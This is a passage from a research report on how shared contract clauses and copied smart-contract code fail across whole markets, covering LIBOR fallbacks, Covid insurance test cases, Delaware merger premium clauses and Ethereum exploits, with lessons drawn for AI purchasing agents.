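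To find out why, he looked at deals between two law firms and compared the opening text of each contract with the firms' earlier contracts. If the text was nearly identical to one firm's and clearly different from the other's, he concluded that the first firm had supplied the draft. The final contract had a dispute clause 87% of the time when that firm's template had one, and 15% of the time when it didn't. The other firm's usual practice made almost no difference, which suggests that the lawyers rarely discussed the clause.

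Nyarko found that changing law firms affected whether a company's contracts had a dispute clause, even when the company had to move because its old firm had collapsed. This suggests that companies weren't simply choosing firms whose templates suited them. Partners who switched to a new template also kept their clients about as often as those who did not, so clients don't seem to have cared which template their lawyers used.

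Lawyers did not respond to changes in the law either. US Supreme Court rulings in 2011 made it harder to sue a company away from home, and a 2013 ruling made courts more likely to enforce dispute clauses. The rulings gave companies more reason to include such clauses, but Nyarko found no increase in their use beyond the existing trend.

The lawyers whom Nyarko informally surveyed rejected the explanation that the clause isn't worth the cost of negotiating. According to Nyarko's own summary, *The (W)hole Story* (2019), they called the omission "borderline malpractice", and even lawyers who had left the clause out of their own deals considered it essential. The survey was small, though, and few lawyers would admit to thinking such a clause unimportant. The study also covers only one type of clause, but it shows how a gap in a template can pass through two teams of lawyers unchallenged. An agent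 that checks only the terms in front of it could miss the same gap.

### One ruling, thousands of contracts

When a court reinterprets a boilerplate clause, the change also affects people who use the clause but have never heard of the case. In *The Butterfly Effect in Boilerplate Contract Interpretation*, Coyle (2019) calls this the butterfly effect. The people affected have no say beforehand, and nobody notifies them afterwards.

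A court ruling on shared wording can help many parties at once. Many contracts choose "the laws of the State of New York", which could be read to include New York's rules on when to apply another state's law. In 2012, New York's highest court ruled that the phrase does not include those rules. Most users of the clause wanted that result, and they got it without rewriting their contracts.

A 1992 ruling by the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for six states including Colorado and Kansas, had the opposite effect. The case involved a clause that made Johnson County, Kansas, the proper place for a lawsuit. With little explanation, the court held that the clause allowed only state courts, so the defendant could not move the case to federal court. Every other federal appeals court that has considered this interpretation has rejected it, and surveys suggest that most lawyers who write such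 clauses don't intend it.

The Tenth Circuit applied its rule again in 1997, to Sterling Boiler & Mechanical. The company's contract placed lawsuits in the County of El Paso, Colorado. The employee who negotiated the contract swore that he had understood the clause to allow lawsuits in either state or federal court. Sterling Boiler lost, and the court ordered it to pay the other side's legal fees.

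An AI model could easily make Sterling Boiler's mistake. Most courts and lawyers think that naming a county allows suits in both state and federal court. A model that has learned this usual meaning would be right in most of the country, but in Colorado every agent running on it would make the same error.

Bagchi (2019) argues that courts should look beyond the parties for evidence of what a clause reasonably means, which would take account of the clause's other users. This approach could have helped Sterling Boiler. It would have been harder to apply to the pari passu clause, because market participants knew which interpretation they disliked but had little evidence of what the clause meant.

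### Clauses that fail when someone moves or combines them

A clause that has worked well for years can be faulty in a new contract. Lawyers build long contracts from self-contained parts, which saves time and lets specialists work on separate sections. In *Systemic Risk of Contract*, Kastner (2022) identifies three risks in this method.

She calls the first "intertextualism", where a clause is clear by itself but another clause makes its effect uncertain. Suppose the carton platform corrects its renewal clause to give buyers 30 days from the order date to cancel, then adds a standard clause under which any notice takes effect three working days after it is sent. A buyer who sends a cancellation notice on day 29 can't be sure it is in time.

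"Modular drift" occurs when a drafter moves a clause into a different kind of deal. The negative pledge clause that Scott and colleagues discuss is an example. Under this clause, a borrower that offers its assets as security to another lender must give its bondholders an equal share in that security. This makes sense for a company whose assets a court can sell. The clause gives foreign investors little protection when they hold a country's bonds, because they can't seize property inside its borders. It can still hinder an emergency loan from a foreign central bank that has to take security.

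Kastner's third risk is the "latent trigger", in which dividing a contract into parts hides how one clause can set off another. The platform's terms might treat any unpaid charge as a breach, and a separate section might suspend the account of any buyer in breach. If a business withheld a disputed $500, all its other orders could then stop.

These faults are hard to catch by checking clauses one at a time. The clause identifier in the Legal Context Protocol can confirm that a dispute clause matches a published text, but it can't show whether that text fits the rest of the contract. If agents assembled contracts from approved clauses, a contract could still be faulty even though each clause passed its check.

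### Whether standard terms survive because they work

Several of the lawyers Scott and colleagues interviewed thought the bond market worked well despite its odd clauses. Countries seldom default, and most defaults end in a friendly renegotiation. Governments repay mainly to protect their reputations, and judges usually reach a sensible result. Delaying a sale to perfect the contract could cost a government more than the flaw would.

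Vague wording can also be a sensible choice. Two sides that can't agree on every exception to a rule can save time by using a general phrase and leaving a court to apply it in the unlikely event of a dispute. This may explain why a lawyer first uses odd wording, but it doesn't explain why later deals copy it. One interviewee who defended such compromises was "flabbergasted" to learn how many governments had the power to correct their own bonds.

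Bond prices offer a more direct test of whether investors knew about the landmines. If they had, the prices would already have reflected them. But when one of the researchers wrote in the *Financial Times* about the landmines in troubled countries' bonds, prices moved significantly in every case. This preliminary result suggests that investors had not known.

Competition probably works better for terms with an obvious price. Nyarko cites research by Badawi and de Fontenay on company mergers, which found that lawyers bargained hard over the fee for abandoning a deal and that the first draft had little influence on that fee. The first draft mattered more for clauses that are hard to value in money. The carton platform's renewal clause is also hard to value, because its cost stays hidden for a month and a buyer comparing offers would see only the price of the cartons.

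Research on bad clauses is biased toward those that lasted and caused harm. Scholars study the pari passu clause because it caused a disaster, while a clause that lawyers quietly fixed in a week leaves little to study. Bad clauses can clearly survive for decades in an expensive market full of experts, but nobody appears to know what share of them do.

### The case for central drafting

If no single user has enough reason to fix a shared clause, an organisation that writes it for everyone might maintain it better. Drahozal (2024), in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, reasons that a clause from such an organisation is less likely to lose its meaning through copying, and that the organisation is more likely to revise it after a mistaken court ruling. His examples include the arbitration bodies whose clauses AI agents may soon choose from online catalogues.

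The pari passu story supports the point about revision, since the clause changed soon after the leading lawyers and officials met. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019) also finds that widespread change depends on industry-wide events that signal to lawyers that others will change their clauses too. Large law firms seem to speed up such change.

Central drafting prevents errors less reliably. The inherited landmines spread because lawyers in the 1990s adopted a common model for sovereign bonds and later treated it as almost untouchable. Nyarko notes that corporate bonds also have model forms and thinks they make poor terms more likely to persist. A central text therefore needs an owner who watches for problems and has the authority to act on them. Existing contracts keep the old wording unless the parties amend them or a protocol or statute changes many at once.

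### What cheap comparison and revision would change

AI agents could compare a clause with thousands of others in seconds and draft a replacement almost for free. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would remove bad clauses faster, but evidence from human contracts suggests where it would help.

Lack of time would matter much less for AI agents. An agent could have told the young lawyer's firm that its form was faulty, or noticed that a contract had no dispute clause. A simple comparison of contracts would also reveal accidental departures from standard wording, such as a cross-default clause that covers every debt when most cover only foreign debt.

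Comparing contracts would not reveal a fault that nearly all of them share. An agent that treated the most common wording as correct would approve the faulty negative pledge clause in every bond that used it, and might flag a corrected version as a mistake. To find the fault, the agent would have to work out what the clause does in a particular deal.

Easier drafting wouldn't remove the fear of changing first, because the fear comes from how others might react. Agents might reduce it by making conditional offers, such as offering to adopt a new clause once half the market has agreed to do the same. This would be a faster version of the October 2014 meetings, but it would need a forum that everyone trusted. New wording can also still cast doubt on the wording of old contracts, which matters more for a ten-year supply agreement than for a single order of cartons.

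The incentives would change least. A purchasing agent may spot a bad renewal clause and draft a perfect replacement, but the platform wrote the terms and earns $500 from each unwanted renewal. Unless the agent can negotiate or buy elsewhere, it must accept the clause or go without. The platform's own agents could also search for wording that favours the platform and that buyers tend to overlook, which would make deliberate landmines easier to produce.

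Easy revision could even create new faults. Argentina's clause had four words that the oldest version lacked, "in right of payment", and the court gave them a meaning that few people in the market had intended. Agents that reworded clauses in every deal would produce many more such differences, and a court might later decide that each one was deliberate.

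## Standard clauses that failed across a market, and how they were repaired

Correcting a template protects only contracts made afterward. In three recent cases, a standard clause failed or came into doubt in many existing contracts, and many of them were repaired together. Derivatives traders signed a common amendment, a British regulator took sample insurance policies to court, and Delaware changed its company law, but even the fastest of these repairs took months.

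### LIBOR: a fallback meant for a bad day

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It set the interest payments on loans and bonds, and on derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. A company might borrow at "LIBOR plus 1%", so its payments rose and fell with LIBOR.

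Many of these contracts had a fallback clause for days when LIBOR wasn't published. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal LIBOR Transition Legislation* (2022), some fallbacks relied on another rate based on LIBOR, and others on a poll. Typically, someone would ask several banks for quotes or use the last published rate. This worked well enough for a short interruption, because the banks could still give quotes and yesterday's rate was close to today's.

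The fallback clause made little sense if LIBOR ended for good. Banks had no reason to keep answering polls for thousands of old contracts, so the last published rate could apply for years. Suppose a company had borrowed $10 million at LIBOR plus 1%, and the last published rate was 5%. The company would owe $600,000 a year until the loan ended. If market rates fell to 2%, it would pay twice as much as the parties had intended, and if rates rose to 8%, the lender would lose instead. An outside event had changed what the clause did in every contract that used it, without any court reinterpreting it.

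The market had plenty of warning that LIBOR would end. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* cites a July 2017 speech on LIBOR's future by Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA announced LIBOR's end dates in March 2021.

### One signature for many contracts

Most derivatives linked to LIBOR used definitions published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. ISDA could change its definitions for new contracts, but older contracts kept the old ones. A large bank would have had to renegotiate with each of its trading partners. ISDA's 2020 protocol avoided this as follows:

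1. ISDA wrote a new fallback for the permanent end of a rate. ISDA finalised the text on 23 October 2020, to take effect on 25 January 2021.
2. A firm that wanted the new fallback in its old contracts signed the protocol once.
3. Its signature was an agreement to make the same change with every other firm that signed.
4. If both parties to a contract had signed, the new fallback became part of it. If only one had, nothing changed.

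Signing was voluntary. O'Malia (2021), in *Countdown to New Fallbacks*, counted more than 5,900 signatories in about 70 jurisdictions less than two weeks before the protocol took effect. By the time it did, there were over 12,000, according to Linklaters' *ISDA 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol becomes effective*, so about half apparently signed in the final two weeks. 12,000 firms form about 72 million possible pairs. Most of those pairs had no contract with each other, but any that did could amend it without negotiating.

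A contract changes only if both parties sign, so the share of contracts repaired can be smaller than the share of firms that sign. If contracts were spread evenly among firms and half the firms signed, only a quarter of the contracts would change. But a few large banks are party to a great many derivatives, so their signatures affected far more contracts than the average firm's did.

The new fallback also had to be acceptable to both sides. It replaced LIBOR with overnight rates, which Brattle's *Understanding IBOR Benchmark Fallbacks* describes as structurally different from LIBOR, and added a fixed amount to cover the usual gap between the two. A firm could therefore sign without expecting to lose money to its trading partner.

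### Why the United States also needed a statute

The protocol covered derivatives between firms that chose to sign it. It did not help with bonds that had thousands of holders, all of whom would usually have had to agree to a new interest rate. American lawyers used the term "tough legacy" for contracts like these, which would outlast LIBOR and had no workable fallback.

Congress dealt with LIBOR contracts that lacked a workable fallback in the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022. Under *LIBOR contracts*, the U.S. Code section on replacement rates, a rate chosen by the Federal Reserve Board automatically replaces LIBOR in any contract that has no fallback, or whose fallback identifies neither a specific replacement rate nor a person who can choose one. Fallbacks based on LIBOR itself or on a poll don't count.

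According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation ZZ*, the Act's aims include preventing lawsuits over these contracts and letting contracts with a clear, practicable replacement rate work as written. The Act therefore had little effect on contracts whose drafters had planned ahead. The LSTA (2023), a trade body for the corporate loan market, expected the Act to have no significant effect on US syndicated loans, which groups of lenders make together, but more effect on some older single-lender loans and on securities backed by pools of loans.

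Britain also used a repair that left the wording of the contracts unchanged and kept the rates they referred to available. Brattle reports that in April 2023 the FCA required LIBOR's publisher to keep producing three US dollar rates by a synthetic method until 30 September 2024, for use in old contracts only.

The transition took more than seven years, from Bailey's speech to the end of the synthetic dollar rates. Its total cost is hard to establish because much of the money went on legal and technical work inside thousands of firms. But the long notice gave firms time to do most of that work before the old clauses caused any damage.

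### Business interruption insurance: 21 policies for 700

British businesses had no such warning in March 2020, when the government ordered many of them to close because of Covid-19. Some had business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost when a business can't operate. Basic cover usually applies after physical damage such as a fire. The disputed policies went further, many of them covering closures caused by a disease near the premises or by an authority restricting access.

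The clauses suited a local outbreak, and it was unclear how they applied to a pandemic. Suppose a café's policy covered disease within a certain distance, and someone nearby caught Covid-19. Insurers argued that such a café would have lost its customers anyway, because the government closed the whole country in response to cases everywhere. By that argument, the more widely a disease spread, the less the policy would pay.

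The FCA said that some insurers accepted liability and others disputed it. It identified 370,000 policyholders who might be affected, holding 700 types of policy from 60 insurers, an average of about 530 policyholders per type. Most policyholders could not have afforded to take an insurer to court on their own, and separate cases might have produced conflicting rulings.

The FCA instead chose 21 policy types from eight insurers as a representative sample and argued the policyholders' side itself. The insurers agreed to use a special scheme for questions of general importance to financial markets (UK Supreme Court, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others*, 2021). Nobody had used the scheme before, according to 7KBW's *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Limited and others* (2021).

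The case took about seven months, which is quick for a commercial dispute of this size. The FCA began it in June 2020, and the High Court heard it in July and gave judgment on 15 September. The Supreme Court heard the appeals in November and decided them on 15 January 2021. That decision still came ten months after the first closures, a long time for a café with no income.

The High Court found that 12 of the 21 policies provided some cover in principle, as JD Supra's *A New Approach to Causation* reports. The Supreme Court then unanimously dismissed the insurers' appeals and allowed all four of the FCA's, two with qualifications, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supreme Court ruling on business interruption insurance* (2021). On the disease clauses, the Supreme Court decided that every case of Covid-19 in the country had helped to cause the closures, so one case within the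 stated distance was enough to establish causation.

The ruling settled what certain wordings meant without changing the text of any policy, and other insurers had to expect that courts would interpret similar clauses the same way. Each business still had to show that its own policy had matching wording and how much it had lost. Insurers bore the direct cost because they now had to pay claims they had refused.

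The outcome also depended on small differences in wording. The UK Supreme Court (2021) had to consider 28 clauses in the 21 policies, and 7KBW notes that one insurer, Ecclesiastical, won in the High Court and the FCA did not appeal that part. If every insurer had used the same clause, the case would have been simpler, and either all the insurers would have been liable or none.

### Mergers: a clause that nobody had tested

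The buyer of a listed company usually pays shareholders more than the market price, and the extra amount is called the premium. According to *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025), the premium was $12 billion when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022.

The buyer pays the premium to the shareholders but signs the merger agreement with the company they own, called the target. If the buyer breaks the agreement, the target can sue, but it would not have received the premium. The shareholders lose the premium but usually have no right to sue under the agreement.

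A federal appeals court exposed this gap in 2005, in a case about the energy company Consolidated Edison. Applying New York law, it decided that the shareholders of Northeast Utilities could not sue for a lost premium of $1.2 billion. Lawyers who represented targets feared that buyers could now walk away from a deal at little cost, and by 2007 they had devised three remedies:

- The agreement could let shareholders sue. Both sides disliked this because it might lead to hundreds of lawsuits.
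- The target could sue as its shareholders' agent. It was doubtful that a company could appoint itself to that role.
- The agreement could define the target's own losses to include the premium. This became the most popular version.

Chan and Petrin report in *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A* (2025) that more than a quarter of the public mergers completed since January 2022 had a clause of the third kind. No court had ruled on whether it worked. In *ConEd Is Not Dead In Delaware* (2023), a memorandum published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the law firm Milbank complains that for 18 years lawyers had let "our hopes, rather than established law" guide their drafting.

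### How a dispute over fees reached the whole market

The question arose in Delaware, whose law governs most large US mergers. Musk tried to abandon the Twitter deal in July 2022, Twitter sued to make him complete it, and he did so in October. Luigi Crispo, who owned 5,500 Twitter shares, had filed his own lawsuit. He later asked for $3 million in legal fees, arguing that his case had helped save the deal. To get the fees, he had to show that his claim for the lost premium had merit when he filed it.

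McCormick (2023), in *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk*, rejected the request. She heads Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles most of the state's company disputes. Her reasoning on the clause was roughly this:

1. Damages for breaking a contract should put the other party in the position it would have been in if the contract had gone ahead.
2. If the merger had gone ahead, the premium would have gone straight to the shareholders, so the target would have received none of it.
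3. A clause that gives the target the premium therefore pays it for something it did not lose. That is a penalty, and courts do not enforce penalties in contracts.
4. The clause could be valid only if it gave the shareholders a right to sue. Even then, they would have to wait until the target could no longer force the buyer to complete the deal.

Crispo lost under either interpretation, so McCormick did not need to choose between them. Lawyers disagree about how much she decided. Aggarwal, Choi and Min treat the decision as a ruling that the clause is unenforceable, while Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Questions Enforceability of Con Ed Provisions* describes it as "not a direct holding". The market reacted before this was settled. A judge's comments in a dispute over one shareholder's legal fees cast doubt on a clause in a large share of pending deals.

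### What the doubt cost

Aggarwal, Choi and Min (2025), in *Contractual Remedies in Mergers*, looked at the share prices of 35 targets with pending mergers under Delaware law. On the day of the decision, the targets' returns were about 0.4 percentage points lower than expected from the rest of the market's returns. The shortfall was 2.3 points over that day and the next two trading days, and 3.7 points over five trading days after the decision. Targets under other states' laws did better over most of these periods.

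The size of the effect is uncertain. With only 35 companies, trouble in a few deals could move the average, and only 14 targets were available for comparison. Daily returns also rebounded four to seven days after the decision. The study did not find that any target had lost a claim for its premium because of the ruling. The fall in prices measures how much investors feared that buyers would walk away.

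Cancellations point weakly in the same direction. Buyers or targets cancelled 2 of 95 Delaware deals signed in the year before the decision and 5 of 96 signed in the year after. These numbers are too small to prove anything, and the researchers could not find the agreements for most of the cancelled deals on their original list.

### Two repairs in nine months

Lawyers began to repair new agreements almost at once. The share of Delaware agreements in the study that let the target sue for the premium on its shareholders' behalf rose from 28% before the decision to 49% in the five months after it. The increase was not limited to the largest law firms. Lawyers made this change much faster than the change to the pari passu clause, probably because the alternative wording already existed and each deal had lawyers on both sides who could agree to use it.

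New wording did not help deals already pending. A buyer would have gained nothing by agreeing to pay larger damages, so a target that asked for the change would have had to offer something in return.

Delaware's legislature could change those contracts without the buyers' consent. A council of the state bar association proposed an amendment on 28 March 2024, the governor signed it on 17 July, and it took effect on 1 August, nine months after the decision. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* lets a merger agreement require a buyer that fails to complete the deal to pay the lost premium, and lets the target keep the money. It applies to agreements signed before or after 1 August, but not to lawsuits already pending or finished by then.

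The amendment repaired existing clauses but did not add any. In *Analysis of Lost Premium Damages Provisions Following the Adoption of DGCL Section 261 Amendments*, Christopher, Chu and Luck warn that a target probably can't claim the premium if its agreement doesn't mention it. Of the 38 agreements they examined from the last five months of 2024, 22 had such a clause. Most of the other 16 capped what a buyer would pay, which made the clause less useful.

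The 22 clauses also show that old wording can persist after a repair. The new law lets shareholders appoint a "representative" to enforce their rights, but only one agreement used that word for the target. Seven still called it the shareholders' "agent", the term from the doubtful 2007 remedy.

The amendment allows "penalties or consequences" in general, so it covers much more than lost premiums. In *Merger Remedies Unbound*, Aggarwal and colleagues support restoring the premium clause but warn that the wider wording could let targets demand punitive fees from buyers, and that excessive fees could keep out rival bidders. If they are right, this quick statutory repair also introduced a new risk across the whole market.

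### Which repair suits which dispute

Shared wording made the repairs easier to apply widely in all three cases. ISDA could write a single amendment because its members already used the same definitions. The FCA could use 21 policies to guide the interpretation of 700 because insurers had used similar clauses. Delaware could fix agreements throughout the market with one section of its company law. If every contract had used its own wording, fewer would have failed together, but lawyers would have had to repair them one at a time.

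Which repair method worked depended largely on who would pay for the repair. A voluntary protocol worked for LIBOR because the new fallback favoured neither side and both wanted to avoid a dispute. In the insurance claims, every extra payment to a café came from its insurer, so a voluntary protocol would not have worked and someone with authority over both sides had to decide.

The hypothetical carton platform is closer to the insurance case because it profits from the faulty clause. Its buyers could all sign a protocol in a minute, but the platform would have no reason to sign. Repairing the clause would take a court, a regulator or a platform that valued its reputation more than the sales.

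Each repair also had a limit. The ISDA protocol did not bind firms that had not signed it, and the court in the test case didn't calculate anyone's loss. Delaware's amendment can't bind courts that apply another state's law. Chan and Petrin argue that the clause was never a penalty, because the shareholders' loss is the best measure of what the target has lost. They urge courts elsewhere not to follow McCormick. Agents that trade across borders could likewise face a clause that has been repaired in some places but is still faulty in others.

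### Months of repair and seconds of trading

AI agents could shorten some stages of a repair, but probably not the longest ones.

| Repair | Time to settle the new text or meaning | Time to put it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| ISDA protocol | 39 months, from Bailey's speech to the final text | 3 months |
| LIBOR Act | 56 months, from the same speech to the President's signature | 15 months, until the main dollar rates ended |
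| FCA test case | 7 months, from the start of the case to the final judgment | Varied from claim to claim |
| Delaware amendment | 5 months, from the decision to the proposal | 4 months |

Agents could have signed the ISDA protocol in an afternoon, saving most of the three months that signing took. The 39 months before that went mainly on public consultation and on choosing a replacement that firms with opposing interests would accept, and faster software doesn't remove that disagreement.

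Agents can make contracts far faster than people. The merger study contains 96 completed or cancelled Delaware deals from the year after *Crispo*. At 200 orders a day, the carton platform's buyers accept 96 contracts in less than 12 hours. If the platform kept its faulty clause for nine months, as long as Delaware took for its repair, buyers would place another 55,000 orders, with $27.5 million of unwanted renewals.

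That total holds only if nobody acts in the meantime, which is unlikely. The platform could correct its terms for new orders in a day, and agents could refuse the old terms as soon as their developers heard about the problem. Buyers who had already accepted the clause would still need help.

A late repair helps people in that position more when the contract is long. A loan linked to LIBOR might have had ten years left to run, so a repair that took five could still protect half of its payments. A carton order renews after a month. By the time a court or legislature had acted, the platform would have charged the buyers and delivered the boxes, so the buyers would need refunds rather than a corrected clause.

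These three cases probably give too favourable a picture of repair. They became famous because the sums were large and because a trade body, a regulator or a legislature intervened. A faulty clause that costs each of several thousand small businesses $500 might never prompt such intervention, and if nobody repaired it, it would not become a well-known case.

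## Copied smart contracts that failed together

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It holds money and moves it automatically when certain conditions are met. Smart contracts are the closest precedent for AI agents that share a template, because the template is the program, many parties copy it, and it runs without a person checking each transaction. When a copied smart contract fails, the money can be gone in half an hour, whereas the repairs to LIBOR contracts, insurance policies and merger agreements took months or years.

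### How much of the code is copied

Most research on copying covers Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts. Researchers collect the code of every contract and count the distinct versions. Two copies of a program may differ only in details such as the owner's address, so some studies remove these values and compare the remaining "skeletons".

*Characterizing Code Clones in the Ethereum Smart Contract Ecosystem* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2019) made the first large count of copied Ethereum contracts. *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (di Angelo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) and Zellic's *All ethereum contracts* cover later years.

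| Count | Up to | Contracts | Distinct versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | December 2018 | 9.9 million | 78,611 skeletons |
| di Angelo and colleagues | January 2022 | 48.3 million | 248,328 skeletons |
| Zellic | February 2025 | 69.8 million | 1,539,859 exact codes |

Zellic's number of versions is higher partly because it treats two programs as different if a single character differs.

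A few programs account for most of the copies. *Not All State is Equal*, an analysis of 50.1 million Ethereum contracts up to May 2025, found that 97% used code that appeared more than once. The most common code accounted for 14.4% of all contracts, the top ten for 51% and the top hundred for 82%. These shares put the concentration index at a minimum of about 0.037, the value it would have if the contracts were split evenly among 27 templates.

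These counts exaggerate how much money depends on copied code. More than half the contracts were active for only a moment, and programs that exist in a single copy hold about two-thirds of the stored data. Many copies also share an owner. For example, He and colleagues found over a million identical wallets belonging to the Bittrex exchange. But *Checking Smart Contracts with Structural Code Embedding* (2020) ignored copies by the same creator and still reported a clone ratio of 51%.

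Copying contracts also spreads their flaws. An automated scan by He and colleagues found possible weaknesses in about 20,000 distinct contracts, or 205,010 counting duplicates. After hackers found a flaw in the prize giveaway of Fomo3D, a popular gambling game with many imitators, they attacked the imitators as well. One of these, LastWinner, lost more than 5,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) in four days.

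A flaw can also spread from one blockchain to another when code is copied. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkelOT*, compared samples of code from Ethereum and three other networks. They found 1,672 programs that appeared in identical form on at least two of the networks, and 145 that appeared on all four.

### Parity: 587 wallets and one library

The Parity wallets failed in November 2017 because they all depended on the same program. They were smart contracts that released money only when several people approved, and many start-ups kept their funds in them. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted* (2017) and Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017) describe what happened:

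1. On 19 July 2017, hackers stole more than $30 million through a flaw in an earlier version. The company behind the wallets, Parity Technologies, released a corrected version the next day.
2. Each new wallet was a small program that relied on a shared "library", a larger program with most of the instructions, including those for sending money.
3. Parity had adapted the library from an ordinary wallet. It therefore still had a function for naming an owner and another for shutting the wallet down. Parity left the library without an owner.
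4. On 6 November, a user called devops199 became the library's owner and shut it down, which deleted its code.
5. The wallets still held their money but could no longer send it. Their owners could not connect them to another library, because the address of the old one was a fixed part of each wallet.

The failure froze 513,774 ether, worth about $170 million at the following week's price, in 587 wallets. Devops199 called it an accident, but the founder of one affected company believed it was deliberate. A programmer had warned Parity in August and recommended a change that would have prevented the failure. Parity interpreted the recommendation as a "convenience enhancement" and left the change for a later update.

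Because the wallets shared one library instead of each having a full copy, a single action disabled all of them. Replacing a shared library can repair every wallet just as quickly, but Parity had hard-coded the library's address in each wallet, so they could not switch to a replacement. Terms that thousands of agents download from one web address carry a similar risk, although the seller can correct the file for future buyers.

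Ethereum's users could have restored the library only by agreeing to a "hard fork", a change to the rules or records that everyone on the network must adopt. Ethereum had a hard fork in 2016 after a theft from an investment fund called the DAO, but some users refused it and continued the old version as a separate blockchain. A Parity employee proposed restoring the library in *EIP-999*, and one commenter compared such proposals to court cases because they set precedents. According to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has no intention of splitting Ethereum over 513,000 stranded ETH*, Parity would not divide the network to recover the money. The Ethereum Improvement Proposals site describes requests to recover frozen funds as "almost never successful".

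*CLUE* (2020) still classed the funds as permanently locked, and found that people had kept sending ether to one of the disabled wallets. Proskauer thought a lawsuit against Parity would be difficult because the software was free and its licence disclaimed liability.

The same mistake now seems rare in contracts that hold much money. Wu's *Enumerating All 69,788,231 Ethereum Contracts* describes a search of every Ethereum contract for those that a stranger could take over in this way. The exploitable ones held about $10. Another contract held about $5,000, but its funds were not directly at risk.

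### Compound: a known weakness that kept causing losses

Compound v2 is a set of smart contracts that lets customers deposit one currency and borrow another against it. More than 100 projects have copied its code, according to BlockSec's *Hundred Finance Incident* (2024). The code had passed an audit by security specialists and had worked well for years.

The copied code had a weakness in how it rounded numbers when calculating what a deposit was worth. Rounding hardly matters in a market with millions of dollars in deposits, but in a newly opened, almost empty market, the error can be large compared with the total deposits. Attackers used this to make a tiny deposit look valuable and borrow other customers' money against it.

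Hundred Finance, which ran a copy of Compound, lost about $7.4 million on 16 April 2023. Hexagate, a security firm, recommended that anyone running a copy put a small permanent deposit into each new market so that it could never be empty. But Onyx lost money through the same weakness that autumn, after opening a market for a new currency. Halborn's *Explained* calls the Onyx attack "a classic example of a preventable hack". On 14 May 2024, Sonne Finance lost about $20 million within 25 minutes, according to Verichains' *Compound V2 Forked Vulnerability*.

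An audit of the code could easily miss the danger, because the danger depended on how a lender opened a new market. Rekt's *Onyx Protocol* notes that Onyx had passed an audit and that conditions in one market made the attack possible. The lenders had copied Compound's program without the knowledge needed to run it safely. Agents could have the same trouble if a contract template is safe only for certain kinds of purchase and the warning is in a guide they never retrieve.

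The empty-market condition also explains why the losses were spread over 13 months. A copy could run safely until its operator opened a new market, so a shared flaw does not always make copies fail at the same time. The closest case from 2026 appears to be Venus, another lender built on Compound's code, which reportedly lost $3.7 million in March through a related weakness.

Owners of other copies have had much less time to fix them. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects, Utopia and FFIST, that used an identical function for giving away tokens. On 20 July 2023, an attacker exploited the function at Utopia, and FFIST lost money the same way seven hours later. Once an attack becomes public, others can scan for contracts with similar code and attack them before their owners fix them.

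Defenders can search in the same way. Cao and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to compare a project's code with code from past attacks. In tests, it caught 98.6% of 207 real attacks, and about 84% of its warnings were correct. A similar tool should be able to search contract templates for clauses that have already caused trouble, but it would find only known kinds of fault.

### Balancer: a rounding error on nine networks

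Balancer runs pools of money that people use to exchange one digital currency for another. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools that used version 2 of its code, as well as pools at other projects that had copied it. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the loss at more than $100 million on nine networks. Other estimates range from $116.6 million (Whale Alert, *Balancer pins $116.6M multi-chain exploit on rounding bug in swap "upscale" function*, 2025) to $128.6 million, partly because they cover different networks and copies of the code.

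The cause was again rounding. Before a trade, the code multiplied an amount by a factor and dropped any fraction. With a factor of about 1.058, an amount of 17 became 17.99, which the code cut back to 17, erasing the increase. With an amount of 17 million, the lost fraction would be too small to matter, so the attackers made many trades with tiny amounts, and the errors added up.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) at OpenZeppelin, a security firm that had audited earlier Balancer pools, traced the flaw to 2021. In those earlier pools, the factor only adjusted for the number of decimal places in each currency, and rounding was safe. According to a comment in the code, there would be no rounding error unless someone changed how the factor worked. Between July and September 2021, Balancer added new kinds of pool that changed the factor to include an exchange rate. A later version of the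 comment left out the warning and said only that the effect should be "minimal".

This resembles the modular drift that Kastner describes in ordinary contracts. The rounding function had not changed, but the pools around it had.

Four firms had audited parts of Balancer's code, each with a different scope, so every audit could be competent and together they could still leave a gap. OpenZeppelin's reviews did not cover the new pools. In October 2021, Trail of Bits reported the rounding problem in one kind of new pool, but left its severity open because it could not determine whether anyone could exploit it. In September 2022, the firm reviewed the pools that later failed, but not the library of mathematical functions they relied on.

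### What could be stopped or reversed

The attack on Balancer began at about 07:40 UTC. According to MEXC's *Balancer* (2025), an automated monitoring service detected it at 07:46. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) found that the attackers took the money in under 30 minutes. Fast detection helped only where the operators could still stop the code.

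| Where the money was | Available control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancer's version 5 stable pools | The period in which Balancer could pause them had expired | Attackers drained them |
| Balancer's version 6 stable pools | The monitoring service could pause them automatically | They avoided heavy losses |
| Berachain, a smaller blockchain | Its operators could halt the whole network | They recovered $12.8 million |
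| Tokens issued by StakeWise | StakeWise could carry out its own recovery | It recovered about $19 million, or 73.5% of one stolen token |
| Parity wallets (2017) | None, short of changing Ethereum | The money stayed frozen |

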